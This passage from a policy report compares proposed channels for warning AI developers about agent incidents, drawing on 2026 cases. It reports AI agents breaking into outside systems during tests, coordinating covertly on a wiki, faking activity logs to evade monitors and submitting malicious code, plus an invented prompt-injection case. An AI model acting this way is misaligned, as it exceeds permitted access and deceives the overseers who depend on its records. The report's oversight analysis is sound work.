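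July was a better test of speed, and the agreement doesn't seem to have helped. Anthropic identified its incidents in Irregular's environment on 24 July. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had done the same kind of thing there. An alert through the Forum on 24 July could have started OpenAI's search five days earlier. Anthropic had begun its search because of a public statement by OpenAI. Members may also have exchanged confidential messages, but nothing in the published dates suggests that either company first learned of the problem from one.

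The Forum plans to extend the agreement to other companies, starting with a pilot for frontier developers that are not members. It is also exploring exchanges with governments.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, within days of the July incidents, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a much more detailed proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents less than four weeks earlier.

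SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, analyse them and recommend controls. Developers and deployers could join, and so could cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Joining is voluntary, but members would then have duties. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the events that a member would have to report:

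- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would also report certain near misses. An operator would have to report even if it had thought the target was simulated, an excuse that several companies had reason to offer that summer. The first item on the list applies whether or not there was harm, so Google would have had to report its three incidents.

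Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data. Members would also send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

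Judging by the July record, four business days looks like an ordinary pace. The table below applies that limit to four incidents, counting from the day the organisation running the agents identified what had happened.

| Incident | Identified | Report due under SAFE | Other developers heard from that organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Monday 20 July | Friday 24 July | 21 July |
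| Claude in Irregular's tests | Friday 24 July | Thursday 30 July | 30 July |
| Claude and GPT in AISI's tests | Tuesday 28 July | Monday 3 August | 3 August |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | By Friday 31 July | By Thursday 6 August | 18 September |

OpenAI beat the limit by three days, although no rule required it to. Anthropic and AISI would have met the limit exactly, and only Google would have missed it, by about six weeks.

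SAFE would also be the wrong recipient for an alert, because it would receive the report in confidence and look for failures that recur across incidents, which needs more than one incident and probably a good deal of time. The draft does promise prompt notice to affected organisations, which would have worked for Medicare or the Philadelphia police if the developer had noticed the incident and belonged to SAFE. But the term naturally means organisations whose systems or data an agent has already reached, and AISI was not one of them on 24 July, the day before it started testing Claude Mythos 5. A rule requiring members to warn organisations that *might* be next would fill this gap, but the published outlines of SAFE don't contain one.

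The rules on evidence may be more useful than the deadlines. After a reportable event, members would keep the prompts, the agent's traces (a step-by-step record of what it did), its calls to outside tools, and its identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* counts nine categories of evidence, including records of when a human approved an action. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared this to an aircraft's flight recorder. The harness, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions, serves as the recorder.

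Anthropic's July search relied on this sort of record. An alert to check for a particular failure is useless to a company that has no such records. TinyFish similarly objects that a list of required evidence in effect decides which incidents exist, because the institution won't see an event that lacks the listed records. That overstates the problem a little, since the draft defines reportable events separately and a missing log would not cancel the duty to report. But an operator without logs may never learn that it has anything to report. The duty to preserve evidence after an event doesn't solve this, because the recording has to be running beforehand.

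The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling its findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The drafters modelled SAFE on the aviation reporting system. *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's critique on CircleID, objects that the aviation system depends on a public intermediary that neither regulates nor competes with those who report, and that SAFE has no equivalent. The draft also gives members no special legal protection for what they disclose.

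Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But he was speaking for one of the sponsors, and most of the organisations he was describing had not yet had to report anything. A bigger problem is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft came out, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the duties would not have applied to the two developers responsible for many of the year's known incidents.

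SAFE has made little visible progress since August. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source software projects, announced on 14 September that the Open Secure AI Alliance had joined it. That month the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and there is no sign of a final version or a first report.

### Three channels through the US government

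The oldest of the government plans is for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). As proposed, it is also the closest of them to a shared alert channel. US industries such as water, finance and healthcare each have an ISAC, which pools warnings about cyberattacks among the companies in that sector. The White House's AI Action Plan called for the AI centre in July 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would share information about threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models, with each other and the government. Federal agencies could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators.

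The AI-ISAC still does not appear to have launched. In February, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called it "a pre-decisional memo right now" and knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government was still weighing how to divide leadership with industry and how to avoid duplicating private groups. Duplication was a reasonable concern because the Forum's agreement was then almost a year old.

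CISA's condition makes a quick start for the AI-ISAC less likely. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump took office. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussion of the administration's newest AI body has left CISA out altogether. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the new body could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, the companies that an AI-ISAC would also have to reach.

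A second scheme does exist. In July 2026 the US government set up a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services, including banks, hospitals and energy networks. Members share the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, so that they don't duplicate one another's work. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source models would take part but didn't name any, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The government created the group under an executive order of 2 June. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises that order, which told agencies to strengthen cyber defences and develop standards for advanced AI.

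This group shares information about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as a bank's payment system, not alerts about AI agents that have escaped from their tests. It would still be a natural place to warn hospitals and banks about a flaw like the one in Artifactory that let OpenAI's agents out. But a company whose agents might behave the same way would also need to know what OpenAI's agents did, which is outside the group's stated purpose. The White House has not published a deadline for sharing or any results.

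The newest scheme began with a demand from the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications on 9 October, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

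*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is responsible for building a system through which AI companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies, including CISA, published voluntary practices for companies on preparing for and responding to incidents.

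No new rule backs the October demand so far, although Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) presented it as a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or regulations, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In November the task force also encouraged reporting by urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. On 12 November it discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarised Reuters.

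Companies that want good relations with the White House may comply even if no rule requires it. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report. State laws that require reports to public authorities partly limit that discretion.

Michael's system has the shortest deadline of any of these schemes, "immediately," but its reports go to federal officials. Those officials could forward a report to other developers within the hour, but nothing made public about the system commits them to do so, and they may hesitate to share a report about one company with its competitors. The system is valuable, but it resembles a smoke alarm wired to the fire station rather than to the alarms in the other bedrooms.

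### A standards body and an international pilot

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an organisation in July to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers and investment firms regulate themselves.

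Under a September accord between the White House and six frontier developers, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

SAFA's announced work is standards and testing, and nobody has presented it as an alert channel. It might become one unintentionally, because a body that tested every major developer's models before release would see a shared weakness before any single developer could, and would know which developers to alert. Irregular was in that position in July, but its own environment had also caused the problem. A tester that the whole industry used could spread one mistake even more widely.

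Smaller developers have reason to ask who would receive the alerts. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez was objecting to who writes the rules, but his complaint would apply more strongly to a warning system. Besides losing influence, as it would if left out of standard-setting, a company left out of alerts would stay exposed to a flaw that its larger competitors already know about.

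Singapore has proposed that countries share reports of AI incidents. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme on 28 October at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. The European Commission and 22 countries attended the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then find a secure way to exchange it. They would test this before considering anything wider.

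Wong argues for the pilot partly because most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them, yet businesses and governments that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses. In the cases of the German wiki and the Australian health portal, the affected organisations were in countries where OpenAI is not based. Many such failures don't meet the threshold of any existing reporting duty. The pilot is still a proposal, and countries have yet to settle who would take part, how quickly messages would have to arrive, or whether governments would pass them on to companies.

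### Could any of them deliver an alert within hours?

The main alert channel in 2026 was the public post, such as OpenAI's statement of 21 July. OpenAI made its disclosures more regular on 16 September, when it released six reports and a framework for tracking, investigating and publishing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways, according to AsiaOne. A public post needs no membership or hub. But attackers can read it too, and lawyers and press officers may want to check every line. The company also chooses whether and when to publish, and Google took seven weeks to do so.

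| Channel | From whom, to whom | What it covers | How fast | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers, to one another | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | No published deadline | No | In use |
| SAFE | Members to a central exchange, and to affected organisations | Unauthorised access, data breaches, some near misses | Four business days to the exchange; affected organisations as soon as possible | On members only | Draft |
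| AI-ISAC | AI companies, agencies and infrastructure operators, to one another | AI-related security threats, including flaws in models | Undecided | Undecided | No known launch |
| Coordination group | AI developers and essential services, to one another | Software flaws that AI finds | No published deadline | No published duty | Set up in July |
| White House process | AI companies to federal officials | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | "Immediately" | Demanded, with no new rule | In design |
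| SAFA | Undecided | Standards and tests before release | Not designed for alerts | Undecided | In planning |
| Singapore's pilot | Countries, to one another | Serious incidents and near misses | Undecided | No | Proposal |
| Public posts | One company to everyone | Whatever the company chooses | Whenever it chooses | Only where a law requires disclosure | In use |

None of these channels commits anyone to alert other developers within hours. The Forum's agreement comes closest, because six of the largest developers have already settled the legal terms, and nothing in the published terms would stop one of them from sending a warning that quickly. But it doesn't commit them to sending warnings, and it has no way to include outside testers, smaller developers, or the deployers who run the models.

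The AI-ISAC would reach a wider group if it opened, and the White House process could too if officials forwarded what they received. Both depend on decisions that the government hasn't announced. SAFE has the clearest rules, but its confidential reports would take days to reach a body whose main purpose is to learn from them.

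## What should set off an alert and what it should say

A smoke alarm sends a warning when its sensor reading crosses a preset level. This condition is its only *trigger*. Nothing gives a comparable reading for AI incidents, so somebody has to notice odd behaviour, realise that an AI system is behind it and judge whether it concerns anyone else. Existing laws give little help with that judgement because they mostly define an incident by the harm it does, and a warning is most useful before anyone knows how much harm there will be.

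### Who notices first

Automated monitors are the closest equivalent to a smoke sensor because they run all the time and can check every action an agent takes. One raised an alert about OpenAI's agents on 19 July, and another caught AISI's agents on 28 July. Monitors are weakest where alarming behaviour is normal, as in a hacking test, and where agents, unlike smoke, can tamper with the records that the monitor reads. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local's summary of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI's monitor detected data leaving the network, which is probably harder to fake than a log entry.

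Staff can interpret activity that a monitor can only flag, because they know which test was running and why. They can also dismiss a warning by finding a harmless explanation for it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated such signs, so it is unclear why the May activity did not lead to further action. Staff can also search old records, as Anthropic's staff did in July, but they need to know what to look for.

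Outside researchers found the German wiki and the attack on RubyGems. They have no reason to play down what they find, but they cannot see a company's internal tests, and they usually study one product at a time. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, says in the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* that someone who spots a flaw in one model isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. Flaw reports also often go to a single vendor, which may be the only company able to warn the others.

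Victims have the best evidence of what happened on their own systems, and Hugging Face stopped its intruder without outside help, as KQED notes. But victims may not know whose model was involved, and some never notice the intrusion. To help catch such cases, developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to tell users and other companies how to report incidents directly.

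The newest source of alerts is other AI agents. In September, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on two new hotlines that let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Such misbehaviour may have many witnesses. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board that they used to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The other 500 or so apparently took no part, and a report from any one of them might have exposed the attack.

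An alert system should not rely on AI agents to report misbehaviour. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so the agents best placed to see the misbehaviour may be the least likely to treat it as wrong. An agent in a properly sealed test cannot reach an outside hotline unless the developer opens a route to it. An attacker could also plant hidden text that makes agents send false reports. An agent's report is therefore a good reason for a person to investigate, but it should not set off an alert by itself.

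A shared channel should accept a first warning from any of these sources. A channel open only to alerts from developers would have excluded Hugging Face, which gave the first warning in July.

### An attack on AI or an attack by AI

The type of incident affects who else needs to hear about it. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for instance by feeding it malicious instructions, tampering with its training data or stealing the model. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction.

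The hidden text on the hotel's web page in the invented booking agent case belongs in the first category. An alert about it should go to anyone whose agents read web pages, whichever model they use. An alert about a model that attacks real companies during tests should go first to the people running that model or a closely related one.

The same event can fit both categories. Hugging Face saw the July breach as an attack by an unknown intruder, while OpenAI saw it as a malfunction of its own agents. A channel that required senders to choose a category, and used that choice to pick the recipients, could have sent the two companies' warnings to different recipients. Senders should be able to answer "don't know" when asked for a category.

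*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It adopted a working definition that covers both events that caused harm and events that could have. Lawmakers have mostly chosen much narrower definitions.

### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits to four kinds of event:

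- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

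Under the law, "catastrophic" means that the model would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses this definition word for word but sets a shorter deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Illinois has adopted the same definition.

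The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act as an AI system's malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Two sets of EU duties use this definition. The first, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and most of these duties do not apply until December 2027. The second already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice specifies the deadline in days.

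| Rule | Event | First report due | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Deciding that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learning that the developer's model was involved |
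| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same |

Each of these deadlines runs from when the developer finds out about the incident. In the Hugging Face breach, most of the delay came before that point, so even a 24-hour limit would have made little difference.

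The reports also go to governments. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests and let the receiving agency forward them to other public bodies. Neither law gives other developers a copy. At best, they would learn something from the annual summaries of anonymised, combined figures that California starts producing in 2027 and New York in 2028.

### The Hugging Face breach and a refused piece of code

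*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tested the states' definition against the Hugging Face breach within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Three of the four kinds of event in the definition require actual harm on a scale the breach did not approach. The breach could therefore qualify only as deception of the developer, which has several conditions that must all be met.

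They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but no public information at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation exception probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack. The hardest requirement to meet was a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

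METR's finding about faked logs, published in late August, makes the case for the deception part much stronger. There is also a case for the last part, because the law lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and the evasion of control as routes to catastrophe. But the legal test is whether this event showed that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion had become materially more likely, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

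On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR had not yet published its findings. The office later told the news site that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

It is less clear whether EU rules required a report. The stolen code and secrets might count as serious harm to property, and the code of practice explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting limit. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict.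 OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, but that doesn't show it was required to.

The breach meets two of the conditions on SAFE's draft list because the agents accessed somebody else's system without authorisation and took confidential information. This can be decided quickly, without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

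During AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. If the maintainer had accepted it, people who installed the project could have run the code on their own machines. Nobody did, so this near miss doesn't meet any part of the state definition that requires harm. It doesn't meet the deception part either, because that part covers only deception of the model's own developer, and the target here was a stranger.

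Under the AI Act, an event that caused no serious harm is not a serious incident. The code of practice mentions near misses only as supporting data for a report on a serious incident. SAFE would probably cover the refused code, since its confidential channel is also meant for agent misbehaviour and "operational near misses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

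| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Refused code |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Arguable; California said no | No |
| EU AI Act | Arguable | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within 5 days | Only as background to a serious incident |
| SAFE draft | Yes | Probably, as a near miss |

The refused code was still worth an alert because it showed that a model other organisations were running or testing would attack an uninvolved project. Anyone with old test records could have searched them for similar attempts.

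### How broad should the trigger be?

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reporting to be tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that a broad definition would produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. It also expects that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, making their reports impossible to compare.

GovAI's brief takes nearly the opposite view. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. It points out that several places already had reporting laws in 2026, yet the public heard about the year's incidents from independent researchers and from voluntary statements by companies, victims and government testers.

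The record supports GovAI on this. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53 either. OpenAI, a member of the Forum, now wants the law to be stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

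*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) finds that the German wiki OpenAI's agents used as a message board does not meet the EU definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and filling a disused wiki with agents' posts falls well short of serious harm to property. Hennis sells AI compliance training and was giving a personal reading of the text, but that reading is hard to fault. Although the wiki did almost no damage, other developers would have wanted to know about it because it was evidence that agents were coordinating in a place where their developer was not looking.

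Arnold and Llerena also argue that a law should not make reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to greater danger, because officials often cannot tell until they have the details that a report would contain. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards. They argue that this wide scope is practical if companies have to provide little information in each report. California's form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use.

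A short form helps the sender, but someone still has to read every report, so the Forum's worry about volume remains. That worry applies more to vague triggers than to triggers that require little harm. If developers had to report all suspicious behaviour in hacking tests, Anthropic's 141,006 test runs could have produced thousands of reports, because those tests call for it. If developers had to report only when a model acted against a real outside system, the same runs would have produced six. The second trigger requires no harm, but it is still narrow because it names a specific event.

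An alert could use a trigger of this kind, with two conditions:

1. An AI system acted, or tried to act, on somebody else's system without permission, or somebody defeated its safeguards in real use.
2. Another organisation could plausibly have the same problem and could check for it.

The Hugging Face breach, the refused code and the wiki all meet both conditions. A stolen password meets at most the first. A jailbreak that a company's own testers find is not "real use", and it can go through slower channels such as the Forum's agreement. Secret messages between agents that stay inside one company's network would also go through those channels. Excluding them from alerts has a drawback, because such messages were among the earliest signs of trouble at OpenAI. But a rule broad enough to include everything odd that happens inside a developer would again produce too many alerts. Even the narrower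 rule will cause some false alarms, and how many the recipients can tolerate is a separate question.

This threshold can be much lower than the one for legal reports because alerts and reports serve different purposes. A home smoke alarm sounds for a burning pan, but nobody has to file an official report about it. When an AI incident meets the two conditions, the developer would alert the others within hours, and its lawyers would then work out whether it also owed a report to New York within 72 hours or to California within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments can often wait longer for a full report on an event like the Hugging Face breach, so that the company can concentrate on fixing it. Other companies with the same weakness need to be warned sooner.

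The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can create a duty to report. An alert would not create one under the New York law, but it would be a dated record of what the developer knew. That matters because the law's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. An alert should therefore include only observations and leave out any view on whether the event meets a legal definition. Most alerts, though, would concern events far less serious than a critical safety incident.

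### A first alert that does not explain the cause

Reporting rules separate the first notice from the explanation. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act lets a company send an incomplete report and finish it later. The code of practice leaves the root cause out of the initial report. It calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Arnold and Llerena also suggest sending a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with the repair.

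An alert to other companies can be shorter still, since its readers only need enough to decide whether to look at their own systems. Six items would do:

- **What the sender saw**, with times. Details such as server names can let a reader recognise its own machines.
- **Which model or tool was involved**, or a plain statement that the sender doesn't know. The name of a model tells a reader at once whether the alert is about something they run.
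- **How sure the sender is**, with separate answers for what happened and for why. A company can be certain that data left its network while only guessing at the reason.
- **What to check**, described so that readers with a different set-up can also use it. "Check whether your agents have contacted outside systems" would have applied to AISI's open tests in July as well as to sealed ones.
- **How far readers may pass it on.** Deployers and contractors may need the warning, but publishing a trick that still works would help attackers.
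- **When the next update will come.** Without a time, readers must either keep asking, which takes the sender's staff away from the incident, or assume that silence means the problem is over.

Here is how the travel company in the invented case might fill them in. Larch 2 is an imaginary model.

> **Alert 1, Tuesday, 14:20**
>
> Seen: At 11:05 today our booking agent read a hotel's web page and sent one customer's card details to an outside address. The page contains hidden text telling AI agents to do this.
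>
> Model and tool: Larch 2 with a web browser. We have not tried other models.
>
> How sure: We are certain that the agent sent the details and fairly sure that the hidden text was the reason. We don't know how many other pages contain it.
>
> Check: Search your agents' outgoing traffic since Friday, when the page last changed, for the attached address. Do this whichever model you use.
>
> Pass on to: Your security staff and any company that runs agents for you. Please don't publish the hidden text, which still works.
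>
> Next update: 20:00 today, even if we have nothing new.

The company could write this three hours after the event, before it knows who planted the text, why the model's safeguards failed or whether other customers lost money. A bank that uses the same model can start searching its own traffic without those answers. The second update can correct the first. For example, if the hidden text turns out not to affect other models, the company can tell their users to stop looking.

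### FLARE-AI as a starting point

FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI products released in June 2026, already provides a format for part of this. Its makers first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity groups and organisations that collect flaw reports. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the systems varied widely in what they covered, how many questions they included and whether they allowed anonymous reports. Some did not collect details that a recipient needs to judge urgency. The makers also took advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations.

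Anyone can fill in the form on FLARE-AI's website. It starts with three questions that sort the report by type, and the later steps, eight in all, show only the fields that apply to that type. The form produces a machine-readable report, with each fact in a labelled field that software can find. The person reporting can then send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. This addresses McIlvenny's complaint about reports that reach only one vendor, though the sender still has to guess who else might be affected.

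Alerts with labelled fields would save time. A recipient's software could check the model named in the alert against a list of the models the company runs, and page the engineer on duty if there was a match. With a free-text email, somebody has to open it and know whether the company runs that model. Shared names for models and types of flaw would also make it easier to notice that two alerts describe the same event, as the messages from Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually turned out to do.

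FLARE-AI's form is for someone who has found a flaw and has time to describe it. An engineer handling an incident has less time and knows less, so an alert version should require only the six items above, accept "unknown" for most of them and let the sender fill in the remaining fields later. It would also have to let the sender correct or withdraw an earlier alert under the same reference number, so that recipients' software stops acting on information that turned out to be wrong.

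## Why a developer might not send the alert

An engineer who has filled in all six items of an alert usually still needs permission to send it. Interlinked smoke alarms have no such step, because one owner installs them all and nobody can hold back the signal. AI developers compete with one another, and any of them can decide not to send an alert.

### The sender pays and the recipients benefit

After a developer sends an alert, victims may sue, regulators may open an inquiry, and competitors may use the news to win customers or learn about an unreleased model. The sender bears these risks, but most of the benefit goes to the recipients, who can look for the same problem in their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May brief that the value of sharing falls quickly once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

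An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might not send an alert. Two developers, A and B, each find one flaw a year that the other also has. A developer loses 2 points for sending an alert and gains 5 for receiving one. Each decides whether to send without knowing what the other will do. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B sends | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
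| **A stays silent** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B sends, A gets 3 by sending and 5 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A loses 2 by sending and gets 0 by staying silent. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0 when both could have had 3, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If one person owned both companies, as a homeowner owns all the alarms, they would send every alert, because each one takes 2 from the sender and gives 5 to the receiver.

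Real developers deal with each other for years, which can change the result. Suppose A and B both send alerts until one catches the other holding one back, and then both stop for good. If A stays silent this year, it saves 2 points but loses 3 in every later year. Sending is worthwhile for A as long as there is at least a 40% chance, after each year, that the arrangement will last another.

That assumes B always finds out, but silence is hard to detect. If the chance of another year is 75% each time, the companies will have three more years on average, so A risks losing 9 points to save 2. Silence then benefits A only if B has less than about a 22% chance of discovering it. B is probably more likely to discover it when several companies share the fault through a contractor, as with Irregular's test environment, than when the fault is inside a single company's network.

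Retaliation would also put customers at risk. If the other developers stopped sending alerts to a company that had kept quiet, its customers would go on using a model with flaws that those developers had heard about.

A legal duty to send alerts can make sending the better choice even in a single year, without the threat of retaliation, if the expected penalty for silence is more than 2 points. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if regulators catch one silent company in four, the fine has to be more than 8 points. But a duty that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it a reason not to look hard. Anthropic's search of 141,006 old test runs was voluntary, and a company that expected a fine for each late discovery might not have started it.

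Real companies don't always behave like A and B. Anthropic, for example, published incidents that the victims it reached had not noticed. It may have wanted a reputation for openness, or expected another of Irregular's customers to find the fault anyway. OpenAI's quick disclosure in July is weaker evidence of goodwill, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and had found the name of an OpenAI server.

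### Sharing when interests align

Competitors do share information when they lose little by it. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Forum about "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, but the companies were looking for people who used it on their models in breach of the terms of service. The article relied on people familiar with the matter, and its opening paragraphs give no results.

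In this case the sender is the victim, so it has little to be embarrassed about. It also benefits from sharing the alert, because a copier may use several companies' models and each company sees only part of the activity. The sender's loss from sending an alert, which was 2 points in the example, falls to almost zero. Developers should therefore be more willing to send warnings about attacks *on* AI than about attacks *by* AI, where the sender has to admit that its own model did the damage. Most of the alerts that were missing in July were about attacks by AI.

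Even here the law made the companies hesitate. They remained unsure what they could lawfully share, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, in comments to regulators.

### Lawsuits

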